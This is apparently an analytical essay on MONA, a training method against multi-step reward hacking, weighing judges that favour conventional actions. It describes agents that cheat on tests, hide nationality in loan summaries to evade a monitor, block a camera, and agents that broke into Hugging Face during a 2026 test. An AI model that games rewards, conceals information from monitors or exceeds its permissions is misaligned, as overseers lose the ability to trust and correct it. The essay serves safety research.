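Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper is a formal version of the fourth premise. Farquhar and colleagues draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show how the agent's action affects later states and how those states affect rewards. An agent has a "control incentive" over something in the diagram if it could earn a higher score by controlling that thing directly. Earlier work showed that the diagram allows such an incentive only if a path of arrows leads from the action, through that thing, to a quantity the agent is trained to maximise.

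Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise later rewards as well as the current one. The agent's current action affects those later rewards through later states, so the agent has an incentive to control all of those states. MONA trains the agent to maximise only the current reward and the current approval, and the action cannot affect either of these through later states. The agent therefore has an incentive to control its immediate situation, reward and approval, but nothing after that. In the test-writing task, for example, an agent trained with MONA gains nothing in the first step by making the second step easier.

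The proof makes no assumption about which actions the overseer prefers, so the theorem would also hold for a judge that scored novel actions higher, as long as its scores did not depend on what the agent did later. Most of the protection against multi-step hacking therefore comes from cutting off later rewards, and a preference for conventional actions can only add to it.

The theorem concerns only the incentives that training creates, so an agent might still hack. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model may have acquired a "character" elsewhere that leads it to pursue hacks its training never rewarded. An agent can also start a hack by accident if the first step happens to score well for other reasons.

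Farquhar and colleagues show with a small example how much luck can matter. Lindner recalled it to Filan with numbers like these. One path pays 1, then −10, then 100, for a total of 91. The other pays −1, then 10, then −100, for a total of −91. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path because 1 is more than −1. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the second. An agent that looks three steps ahead takes the first again. A short-sighted agent could therefore happen to take a harmful path that begins well. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less likely in the real world than finding such a path by searching for it, but they could not prove it without strong assumptions about the tasks an agent might face.

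### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings that they built to make multi-step hacking possible. In the two that used language models, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning received the same rewards and differed only in whether rewards from the second step could influence the first.

The first setting is the test-writing task described earlier, in which the agent writes tests, which a judge scores, and then a program. The program's reward depends on how many of those tests it passes, with a penalty for long code. Farquhar and colleagues checked the finished programs against better tests that were not used in training. They trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. The model was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement they told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer.

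After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was cheating openly. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on programs that returned a constant. It earned high rewards but did badly on the better tests. The MONA agent did much better on those tests, despite earning lower rewards. Both agents had tried the trick during training, so MONA's advantage can't be explained by its agent never finding it.

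In the second setting, an agent reviews invented applications for a $5,000 loan. It first summarises the application, then accepts or rejects the applicant after seeing only that summary. A second language model penalises any reference to nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality, English or Welsh, always predicts the rewarded answer, while comparing income with expenses predicts it 70% of the time. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one a reward of −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

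The ordinary agent did much better than that, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. Its performance collapsed when the experimenters changed only the nationality on each application, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. It seems to have hidden the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. For one applicant, who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the agent described a very low debt-to-income ratio when the application listed her as Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when it listed her as English. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its decisions.

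The third setting is the box-pushing game, in which the agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole on a four-by-four grid. Each box earns 1 point, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. An agent can cheat by blocking the camera's view with one box, then pushing both into the hole. The approval reward equalled the reward that a policy that always plays as intended would go on to earn. Heath calculated the rates below from results Google DeepMind published for agents trained with a standard neural-network method.

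| | Cheated | Played as intended | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Heath did not retrain these agents, so the figures confirm the original results but do not replicate them. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from an agent that always cheated. It unlearned the cheating about as quickly as a new agent learned to play properly. MONA can therefore remove a hack the agent already knows, as well as steer it away from discovering one.

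These experiments support the first premise, since ordinary training did produce plans that got past the overseer. They don't show how often this happens, because Farquhar and colleagues chose settings in which hacking was likely. Even then, it did not appear in every setting they tried. In one experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the team expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents experimented with this, and sometimes signalled through the size of their opening bids, but then returned to normal bidding. The team attributes this to the learning set-up and left the experiment out of the main results.

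### What the judges' preferences contributed

Of the three settings, only the test-writing task offers evidence that a judge's preferences made an agent safer. The judge favoured thorough tests without being asked to, and Lindner thinks this is probably the main reason the MONA agent did not write trivial ones. He told Filan that the team wanted the judge to resemble a person who can't fully evaluate the tests but has a rough sense that using the same one every time is strange. If the judge worked this way, it penalised an odd first step without identifying the step's purpose, as the third premise requires.

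Lindner thought the MONA agent would probably have avoided trivial tests even with a judge that scored only correctness. Such a judge would have scored trivial and thorough tests about the same, and the model did not tend to write trivial ones at the start. Filan was less sure, because trivial tests are the shortest and simplest to write.

Trivial tests are also the easiest to get right, which makes Filan's worry more serious. In one published sample, the MONA agent had to capitalise the first and last letter of every word. It wrote three tests with more than one word, and two of them had the wrong expected answer. A judge that scored only correctness would have rewarded it for dropping those tests. Training on the first step alone could then have pushed the agent toward trivial tests, even if it had no plan to exploit them later. The judge's preference for thoroughness may have counteracted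 this pressure.

In the loan experiment, the overseer's preferences had almost no effect. The average penalty was below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both agents, so a slanted summary scored almost the same as a neutral one. The experimenters once accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded references to nationality. The ordinary agent still hid nationality in its summaries instead of stating it, probably because the model already tended not to mention it. The second and third premises failed here, since a slightly negative loan summary looks normal. MONA prevented the hack anyway, because it never rewarded the summary for a correct decision.

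That protection may depend partly on the agent's limited ability. Filan pointed out that a summary could accidentally reveal nationality through small differences in what the model writes about Welsh and English applicants. The second step would then reward the agent for reading those clues. Lindner guessed that this didn't happen because the training was too weak or the model wasn't good enough at decoding, and said that stronger training might still produce it.

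In the box-pushing game, the approval reward had no preference for familiar moves. It gave no extra credit for blocking the camera because the policy it was based on would never go on to push in a second box. The same assumption, that someone other than the agent would take the next steps, caused trouble for the halving plan, where a judge scored the first step low because it expected an ordinary programmer to take over. An overseer who ignores what only this agent would do next gives no credit for setting up either a hack or a brilliant repair.

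Farquhar and colleagues also tried the game without any approval reward. The agent then had to look further ahead to solve the task at all, but MONA avoided the hack better than it did with very noisy approval. So in this game, the agent's safety came from ignoring later rewards, while approval made it competent at the task. Very noisy approval did harm because it sometimes rewarded the wrong steps.

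Heath's experiments show that an incompetent agent can look safe. He replaced the ideal approval reward with one learned from examples, which estimated the chance of intended play and subtracted the chance of cheating. His best agent never cheated, but it played as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so longer training might have brought back either competence or cheating. The same caution applies to judges that reject unusual actions, since a low rate of harm is weak evidence of safety if the agent also stops getting work done.

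### Unusual actions and actions nobody understands

The third premise combines two reasons for a low score. An overseer may reject a step because few practitioners would take it, or because nobody can tell what it would achieve. Both reasons often apply to the same step, but they lead to different scores for the halving plan, one of the four cases below. Most of the examples are invented.

| | The overseer understands the effect | The overseer misses the effect |
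|---|---|---|
| Conventional action | Reading the error log. A judge biased toward the conventional approves it, and rightly. | Compressing a file before sending it, which also hides harmful code from a scanner. The judge approves it. |
| Unusual action | Halving the tests, when the overseer has worked out that about nine rounds are enough. The judge rejects a good action, with no gain in safety. | Changing the server's clock before running the tests, for no reason the overseer can find. The judge rejects it, whether it is harmful or brilliant. |

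The bias can make an agent safer only in the bottom-right case. It blocks the halving plan even though the overseer already knows the plan is harmless, and it does nothing about the compressed file.

An overseer who scored actions by whether their purpose made sense would approve the halving plan and still reject the unexplained clock change. This is closer to what Farquhar and colleagues want from approval, since they hope agents will learn new strategies that people can understand. But this overseer would not catch the compressed file either. Everyone knows why people compress files, so the overseer would not realise there was more to understand.

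Farquhar and colleagues also use compression in an example, where an agent that earns money by using a computer discovers that it can send out ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. A scanner catches the malicious code. If developers use the scanner's alarms as a penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. With MONA, the agent gains no advantage from compression, even if compression doesn't look odd, because a compressed file looks no more useful to the overseer than an uncompressed one.

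Language-model judges sometimes approve harmful work because it looks normal, as the software judge in Wahi's study did when it praised code with serious faults. Those faults were ordinary mistakes, but a judge that misses them in tidy code could also miss deliberate ones.

### How much protection the bias adds

Even in the bottom-right case, a judge may not need bias, defined earlier as a deduction beyond what the evidence supports. If most steps with no visible purpose turn out to be useless, a well-calibrated judge will give them low scores anyway.

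Suppose that the best ordinary step scores 0.60 and that a biased judge subtracts 0.10 from the score of any unfamiliar step. The deduction changes the agent's choice only when the evidence supports a score between 0.60 and 0.70 for the unfamiliar step. Below 0.60, justified caution is already enough reason to reject the step, and above 0.70 the agent chooses it despite the deduction.

Within that narrow range, the deduction blocks both useful steps and harmful steps that look useful. If 5 in 100 of the blocked steps were harmful, the developer would lose 95 good steps to block 5 bad ones. That could be worthwhile if the harm were severe enough, but not for minor reward hacks. Nobody appears to have measured how many of the unusual actions agents propose are the start of a hack, or how judges score them, so there is no basis yet for choosing the size of the deduction.

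The bias could also make an agent harder to monitor. Under the incentive theorem, the agent still has a reason to win approval by any means available in the current step. If a judge gives higher scores to actions that sound like standard practice, the agent can score higher by describing unusual actions as routine. People who read its records would then find it harder to pick out the actions that need checking. This is an inference from how judges respond to wording, and no study has tested it on agents trained with MONA.

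### Harmful futures that look good

The four premises depend on the assumption that an overseer won't give a high score to the first step of a harmful plan. The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned this assumption in *Arguments Against Myopic Training* (2020), before MONA was named. To approve an action for its long-term effects, an overseer has to imagine what will follow. If that future looks good but is actually harmful, the overseer will reward the steps that lead to it, even when training optimizes only one step ahead.

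In Ngo's example, as Filan recounts it, an AI is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines the rest, which will contain propaganda in favour of AI. The overseer may not recognise the propaganda, or may think only about how well the book will sell. Either way, the overseer gives the first paragraph a high score because of the book it would lead to.

Lindner agreed that a policy that does this could be optimal under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it. Training changes an agent gradually, by favouring actions that score slightly better than its current ones. He thought the objection depends on an agent that already plans far ahead and is trying to deceive its overseer.

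Filan answered with a story in which small changes would be enough. An AI makes chemicals, and one of them is mildly intoxicating. The overseer imagines taking it, feeling good and approving of the result, and so approves now. A slightly stronger version scores slightly higher, and so on. Lindner said he had no argument for why this wouldn't work in that story. He thought the problem was that the overseer had let the future reward influence the approval.

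They then narrowed the danger to cases where an overseer can predict that a step will lead to a good result but can't foresee the harmful means. An overseer who can't predict the result gives the step no special credit, and one who also understands how it comes about will reject a harmful plan. Lindner thought the dangerous case was less likely than the other two, but agreed that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, could produce it. In the loan task, traders might notice that a summary secretly encodes the applicant's nationality and bet that the agent will earn a high reward. An overseer who relied on the market price would then reward the hidden message without knowing it was there.

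Requiring approval at every step may not stop a long harmful plan, because an overseer's judgments of the steps are unlikely to be independent. If they were independent, an overseer with an 80% chance of approving each of ten harmful steps would approve all ten only about 11% of the time. But an overseer who wrongly expects the propaganda book to be a good one will make the same mistake about every paragraph.

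A preference for conventional actions offers little protection against this. Filan's other examples include ordinary actions, such as setting up a company and handing a task to another program or person that will pursue the goal in ways the overseer can't predict. The preference would help only if the path to the harmful future began with an unusual step. It could even increase the risk if familiar actions led the overseer to imagine a similarly familiar, reassuring future.

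However, this preference may offer some protection against hacks, because a judge that assumes an ordinary practitioner will carry on from each step won't foresee the rewards of a hack that only the agent would complete. Making the judge better at predicting what the agent will do next would help it recognize the value of the halving plan, but could also lead it into the dangerous middle case, where it rewards a hack because it foresees the payoff but not the method.

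### Harm within a single step

MONA does not try to prevent reward hacking that takes only one step. A chatbot that tells users what they want to hear earns approval for each answer separately, so there is no later reward to cut off. In the test-writing task, an agent could skip the problem and write a program that lists each test's input with its expected output. Agents sometimes did this, but the penalty for long code kept it from being worthwhile.

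Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are usually easier to notice, because an agent has fewer options in one step than in ten and can't move far into situations people don't understand. The argument depends on the size of the step, and they advise developers to use the largest one they can evaluate accurately. Lindner would choose the largest step in which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the safe step for a very capable agent may be quite short, and nobody knows how short it would have to be.

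A preference for conventional actions may help against some hacks within a step but not others. A judge with this preference would probably mark down code that contains a long list of special cases, because such code is unusual. The same judge might not penalize flattery, because flattery is common.

### What changed in 2026

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to train current systems with MONA, and recommended better monitoring for the time being. They thought these systems could do only limited harm, and that people could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it caused a catastrophe.

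The incidents of 2026 weaken the first of these reasons. In August, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, reported on a July attack in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents took part, after exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel. The attack did real harm to an outside company, and METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to find out how the test's scoring worked. People did discover the attack, which fits the claim that they can still detect such behaviour, but they discovered it too late to prevent it.

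The attack makes the need for methods like MONA more urgent, but it doesn't show that they would have worked. It happened during a test, and we can't tell from its details which training rewards, if any, taught the agents to behave this way. An agent that learned the behavior elsewhere could keep it even when trained with MONA.

It is even less clear that a preference for conventional actions would have helped, because competent practitioners routinely probe servers for weaknesses in security tests. A judge that checked only whether each step was standard practice might have approved much of a break-in. It would also have needed to check whether the agents had permission to attack that server, which does not depend on how common the action is.

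No developer appears to have announced that it trains long-running agents on approval alone. The closest common practice is training chatbots on ratings of single responses. Lindner told Filan in 2025 that his team had first tried more realistic agent tasks, but even ordinary reinforcement learning then struggled to train language models over many steps. He expected this to have become much easier and wanted to see MONA tested on an agent that someone would actually build. Heath's 2026 experiments still used the box-pushing game.

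Farquhar and colleagues describe a narrower use of MONA that might suit current systems. A developer may care so much about one safety property that even rare, disguised failures are unacceptable, and may not trust the available monitor to catch them all. If the developer trains an agent against that monitor with ordinary reinforcement learning, the failures that remain are the ones the monitor can't detect. They suggest that MONA may be necessary in such cases, even for a developer that trains its other agents on results.

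## What the preference costs in performance, and when it helps

Farquhar and colleagues expect an agent trained with MONA to earn less reward than one trained on results, "almost by definition", because only the second agent is trained to maximise total reward. Part of the difference is reward the second agent gets by cheating, which a developer loses nothing by giving up. The rest comes from good strategies whose value the overseer did not foresee. A judge that prefers conventional actions adds to this loss, but it can prevent some mistakes.

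### Two guarantees for an unbiased overseer

Farquhar and colleagues prove two theorems about an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. In both, the approval for an action equals the value that some policy would obtain from the next state.

If that policy is the best possible one, the action's reward and approval add up to Q*(s, a), the return from taking action a now and playing perfectly afterwards. An agent that picks the action with the highest Q* in every state is optimal, so any ceiling on capability comes from the overseer rather than from MONA itself. But to give this ideal approval, an overseer would need to know the value of every state under perfect play.

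"Optimal" here means earning the most reward from the environment, which may not be what the designers want. Cheating earns the most reward in the box-pushing game, so approval that was ideal in this sense would teach the agent to cheat. The approval in that experiment was ideal only in that it came from a policy that plays as intended.

The other theorem is the one-step improvement described earlier, in which the agent maximises Q_π(s, a) for an expert's policy π. The expert's own action is always an option, so if the agent made one such choice and then handed over to the expert, it would achieve at least V_π(s), the expert's value in that state. The same holds in the next state, so handing over one step later is no worse. Repeating the argument shows that an agent choosing this way for the whole task does at least as well as the expert, whereas perfect imitation could only match the expert.

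### Adding a penalty for unusual actions

Suppose that a judge estimates Q_π correctly but then deducts something for unusualness:

score(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − λ·u(s, a)

Here u measures how unusual the action is, from 0 for the expert's own action to 1 for something no practitioner would do, and λ is the strength of the bias. The expert's action scores exactly V_π(s), and the agent picks an action that scores at least as much, so

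Q_π(s, a) ≥ V_π(s) + λ·u(s, a) ≥ V_π(s)

The agent's choice is still worth at least as much as the expert's, so the argument for the theorem still holds, and a judge with this bias can't make the agent worse than the expert. But an action that improves on the expert's by less than λu scores below the expert's own action, so the agent never takes it.

In an invented version of the failing-test problem, the expert would start by reading the error log.

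| First step | Chance of repair if the expert continues | u | Score with λ = 0.2 | Score with λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the error log | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Read the log and the server's settings | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.515 |
| Run the tests in reverse order | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

With a λ of 0.2, the agent runs the tests in reverse order, as it would without any bias, so its chance of a repair stays at 0.65. With a λ of 0.3, it reads the log and the settings instead, and its chance drops to 0.53. The switch happens at a λ of about 0.22. The agent still beats the expert, but by 3 percentage points instead of 15, so a developer who checked only whether it outperformed the expert would not notice the loss.

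The guarantee fails if the judge penalises the expert's own actions. This could easily happen, because a judge probably compares actions with ordinary practice, and experts sometimes do rare things. Suppose the expert's action is worth 0.70 with a u of 0.5, and a routine action is worth 0.60 with a u of 0. With a λ of 0.3, the expert's action scores 0.55 and the routine one scores 0.60, so the agent learns the routine action and performs worse than the expert.

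### Plans that need several unusual steps

Even an unbiased judge credits the first step of a plan like this only as far as it expects the agent to follow through.

Extending the earlier two-step example, suppose that a plan has n unusual steps. Completing all of them leads to a repair 90% of the time, abandoning the plan partway leads to one 40% of the time, and reading the log leads to one 50% of the time. If the agent takes each later step with probability q, the first step is worth

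0.40 + 0.50·qⁿ⁻¹

The first step scores higher than reading the log when qⁿ⁻¹ is above 0.2. If the judge deducts 0.15 from the first step for being unusual, qⁿ⁻¹ has to be above 0.5 for it to score higher.

| Unusual steps in the plan | q needed without a penalty | q needed with a penalty of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 45% | 71% |
| 5 | 67% | 84% |
| 10 | 84% | 93% |

Early in training, the agent may seldom finish a novel strategy that it starts. An accurate judge then gives the first step a low score, training makes that step rarer, and the agent gets less practice at the later steps. A penalty on unconventional actions makes this cycle harder to escape.

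The judge's preference can also keep an agent from following a plan whose steps are each useful alone. Suppose three unusual changes would each raise the chance of a repair by 10 percentage points, from 50% to 80% in total, and the judge deducts 0.12 for each. The agent makes none of them, because each deduction is larger than the 0.10 gain. It would still make a single change that added all 30 points, even with the same deduction. MONA does not add up scores across steps, so each step has to score higher than its alternatives by itself.

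### When a penalty prevents mistakes

So far, we have assumed that the judge's scores are accurate except for a penalty on unusual actions. A real judge also makes errors, and an agent that chooses among many proposals will tend to choose one the judge has overrated.

Suppose that an agent can choose among 20 novel options, each with a true value of 0.5, and a conventional option worth 0.7. The judge scores the conventional option accurately, but its scores for the novel ones have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking novel option scores about

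0.5 + 1.87 × 0.2 = 0.87

The best-looking option beats the conventional one about 97% of the time, although it is worse by 0.2. Even far fewer options would cause trouble. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the corresponding multiplier for four options as about 1.03, so the best-looking of four would already average 0.71.

A penalty of 0.2 on novel options lowers the highest novel score to about 0.67 on average, and the agent usually chooses the conventional option. It still mistakenly chooses a novel option about 37% of the time, because the highest score varies from one set of options to the next. The average true value of its choice rises from 0.51 to 0.63. A penalty of 0.3 would cut the mistakes to about 12%.

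*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect behind these mistakes. It showed that people who take value estimates at face value and pick the highest should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is likely to be too high. The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. A correction to the paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1. When the true values are equal, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. When neighbouring true values are 1 apart, the average shortfall is 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. When they are 3 apart, the shortfall is 0.07 and the best option is chosen 98% of the time.

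A disappointing result does not always mean the decision was bad. If the judge were equally unreliable about every option and had no other information, the highest-scoring option would still be the best choice given the scores. In the example, the agent chooses badly because the judge is accurate about the conventional option and unreliable about the novel ones.

Only consistent errors do lasting harm, because training averages out much of the rest over repeated attempts. If a judge overrates a plan every time, training will keep making that plan more likely. Wahi, writing about an agent that rewrote its own instructions, describes how optimisation generally finds the places where the grader's scores don't match performance on the task, because high scores are easiest to get there.

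### How large the penalty should be

To avoid the disappointment, Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting estimates with Bayesian methods, which is in effect the shrinkage described earlier. In the example, every novel option is worth 0.5, so the correct adjustment would set all their scores to 0.5 and prevent any mistakes. A penalty is a rough substitute for this adjustment, and it helps only when the judge's scores are unadjusted. If the scores already account for the judge's errors, adding a penalty mostly makes the judge reject good actions.

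Hu and Tang give a formula for the right threshold. It applies to a single decision in which the errors are independent and the decision-maker knows how good such options usually are. A novel option should replace the current one only if its score is higher by more than

τ = −μ · e² / s²

where μ is the average true advantage of the novel options (negative if most are worse), e is the standard deviation of the judge's errors, and s is the standard deviation of the true advantages.

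In the example, μ is −0.2, e is 0.2 and s is zero, so no score would justify choosing a novel option. If the novel options differed from one another, with an s of 0.1, the threshold would be 0.80, which would still exclude almost all of them. It would fall to 0.20 if s were 0.2 and to 0.05 if s were 0.4. The right penalty depends heavily on how much novel options vary, so a judge that applies the same penalty to unusual actions in every task might be about right for one kind of task and far too harsh for another.

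A threshold that is right for one decision may not help over a whole run. In experiments by Hu and Tang, language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, and the system kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test questions. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of new versions improved on the current one, depending on the setting. With a set of 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on that set than on fresh questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

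Most proposals were harmful, and under the formula, that is a reason for caution. Yet none of the stricter rules tested, including one that used this kind of Bayesian adjustment, reliably beat keeping whichever version scored higher. This is possibly because the current version had itself won partly by luck on the same questions, so new proposals already had to beat an inflated score. These scores came from test results rather than a judge's predictions, and a conventional action's score need not be inflated. Still, the results are a reason not to add a penalty without testing it over a full training run.

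### Methods that discount unusual actions by design

Developers already have ways to hold an agent back from unusual or uncertain actions. The most common is KL regularisation, which subtracts a cost from the reward as the agent's probabilities move away from those of its original policy, π₀. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) For a single choice, the best policy under this cost gives each action a probability proportional to

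π₀(a) · exp(score(a) / β)

where β sets the strength of the cost. Suppose that the agent originally reads the log 20% of the time and proposes the halving plan 0.1% of the time, and that outcome rewards give them average scores of 0.5 and 0.9. With a β of 0.05, the halving plan becomes about 15 times as likely as reading the log. With a β of 0.1, it is only about a quarter as likely. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the right strength is hard to judge, especially when the overseer can't detect the reward hacking that the cost is supposed to prevent.

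A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, limits rare actions more strictly. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, keeps the best-scoring fraction, and chooses at random from what is left. Suppose the starting distribution gives the conventional option from the earlier example a probability of 80% and each of the 20 novel options 1%, and the quantilizer keeps the top half. About three novel options will outscore the conventional one by luck. They take up about 3 of the remaining 50 percentage points, so the agent chooses the conventional option about 94% of the time. This works better than the penalty of 0.2. But if one novel option were really worth 0.95, the agent would choose it at most 2% of the time, however high its score. Farquhar and colleagues add that both the fraction and the starting distribution are difficult to choose.

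Pessimistic reinforcement learning penalizes options for being uncertain rather than for being rare. Researchers mostly use it when an agent must learn from a fixed record of past actions and can't try new ones. A simple version subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from each value estimate. Subtracting one standard deviation from the best-looking novel option gives 0.87 − 0.20 = 0.67, the same score it gets under the novelty penalty of 0.2. But if a closer look at the plan reduced the standard deviation to 0.05 and left the estimate at 0.87, its score would be 0.82 and it would win.

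| | What counts against an action | Who sets the strength | Does better evidence about the action reduce the discount? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased judge | Being rare in practice, or sounding unfamiliar | Nobody | No |
| KL regularisation | Being rare in the agent's original policy | The developer | No |
| Quantilizer | Being rare in the starting distribution | The developer | No |
| Pessimistic reinforcement learning | Having an uncertain value | The developer | Yes |

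Pessimism comes closest to what a careful overseer would do with the halving plan, because checking the plan reduces the discount. A developer can vary the strength of any deliberate method and measure the effect. But the strength of a judge's bias is unknown until someone tests for it, and it may differ by subject.

### What learned approval cost in the box-pushing game

The main MONA experiments provide little evidence about how much a preference for conventional actions reduces performance, because none of the tasks required a novel action. Heath's experiments could have revealed such a reduction. The best agent trained on learned approval played as intended in 11.9% of games, compared with 99.9% with ideal approval.

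The short training runs could explain most or all of this difference. That agent trained for only 1,536 steps, and most of the results come from a single run of each set-up. Its average true return was −0.363. The game deducts 0.01 per step and ends after 50 steps, so this is roughly what an agent would earn if it usually ran out of time.

The learned approval may also have been poor, since it came from two simple statistical models trained on only 512 examples. Heath suggests that their scores may have been noisy enough to discourage both cheating and intended play. If those examples included little good play, the models might also have scored it too low because it was unfamiliar. That would resemble the preference for conventional actions, but the experiments did not test for it. A useful comparison would be to train another agent with ideal approval for the same 1,536 steps. Intended play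 about 12% of the time would mean that short training is enough to explain the gap, while a rate near 99.9% would mean that the learned approval caused it.

### How a judge's errors spread to new cases

The penalty formula treats every action separately, but a trained model generalises from the cases it has seen. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this generalisation in 814 training runs. They trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earns 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 if the grader rejects it, while "I don't know" always earns 0.5. Abstaining is therefore a safe option with a known value, much like reading the log.

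Llama-3.1-8B, one of the trained models, correctly answered 12 of its 750 training questions by naming the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire, but a language-model judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had previously named correctly. It still retained most of the answers, because when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

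They then showed that those few verdicts were enough to cause the loss by copying another judge's rejections and changing only the verdicts on the 12 answers. With none of the 12 rejected, the model refused 31% of the unseen former-state capitals. With four rejected, it refused 85%, and with all 12 rejected, 97%. With a more lenient grader, the model refused 5% when all 12 were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected.

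A judge's errors about individual answers hardly carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge rewarded its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. So misjudging one odd plan may do little harm beyond that case, but doubting a recognisable kind of plan could do much more.

After training, Llama also refused 62 to 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted, depending on the judge. If agents generalise in the same way about unusual plans, the penalty formula underestimates the loss in performance. An agent could stop proposing a plan whose advantage is much larger than λu because it resembles plans that the judge scored low. Using several judges might not prevent this. With a majority vote of five judges, the two main models still lost 85% and 95% of these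 capitals, because the judges had the same doubt. The models trained with KL regularisation throughout, and it did not prevent the loss either.

These results may not carry over to agents. The wording of each question made its category plain, while an agent may find it harder to recognise what makes a plan unusual. Strict grading also caused part of the loss in performance. When graders rejected correct answers at random, often enough to make the models abstain equally often, Llama still lost 50% of the former-state capitals and the other model, Qwen, lost 19%. The judge in the main example accepted only answers that it thought at least 98% likely to be correct. It gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, so the answer received a reward of 0. A reward of 0.96 would have made answering much more attractive than abstaining.

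Yue and Vance did not test agents on multi-step tasks. In their one attempt with a different kind of task, the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories, so it remains unclear how widely the effect applies.

### A discovery that nobody had to approve

When results can be checked automatically, a search can keep a strange idea without anyone predicting that it will work. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2024) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes short programs and a computer runs and scores them. One task was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, so that no three points lie on a line, including lines that wrap around the edges of the grid. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the largest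 set known before had 496.

Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer can verify the new set by checking 130,816 pairs. The score has no noise, so the optimizer's curse does not arise. The discovery shows that a language model can propose something better than the best-known human result when a reliable check filters its proposals. Nobody asked a judge to rate the winning program before it ran, so we don't know whether a judge would have passed over it.

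Farquhar and colleagues recommend MONA mainly for tasks where the measured outcome is an imperfect guide to what people want. They attribute the success of AlphaGo's move 37 to Go's exact definition of winning. A developer who can check outcomes that exactly has little reason to accept MONA's loss in performance.

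## Ways to let good unusual actions through

FunSearch could keep strange programs because a computer checked every one of them. In most agent tasks, developers can check only some results, and their measure of success may reward things they don't want. An overseer could still consider these results when approving actions, but this would raise the scores of hacks that work as well as those of good unusual actions.

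### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The methods differ mainly in how much the score depends on what the agent actually achieves.

In the earlier example of the coding agent, starting by running half of the tests leads to a repair 90% of the time if the agent keeps halving, but only 40% of the time if whoever continues goes back to the error log. Starting with the log leads to a repair 50% of the time, so training favours the unusual step only if that step scores above 0.50. The table assumes an overseer who estimates these chances correctly but would go back to the log if it had to finish the task.

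| Source of the approval | Score for running half of the tests | Approved over the log? | Hack that becomes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how it would finish the task itself | 0.40 | No | Making a bad step look useful |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | 0.40 to 0.90 | Yes, if it thinks the agent is more than 20% likely to keep halving | Promising a good continuation and not delivering it |
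| A stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, makes the forecast | Near 0.90 if the predictor expects the agent to keep halving | Probably | A hack whose payoff the predictor foresees but does not explain |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | 0.40 | No | Steering the overseer into completing a hack unawares |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | 0.90 | Yes | Any hack that works in the simulator |
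| The overseer replays the real task and repeats the calculation of ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.90 | Yes | Any hack that ordinary reinforcement learning could find |

An overseer who finishes the task in a simulator sees real results, but if that overseer abandons the agent's plan, the step still scores 0.40, the same as when an overseer only imagines finishing. The agent could leave a note about which tests to run next, and if the overseer follows it, the score rises toward 0.90. But a note can also lead the overseer through a hack. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent able to influence the overseer has an incentive to take the first step of a hack and let the overseer complete it.

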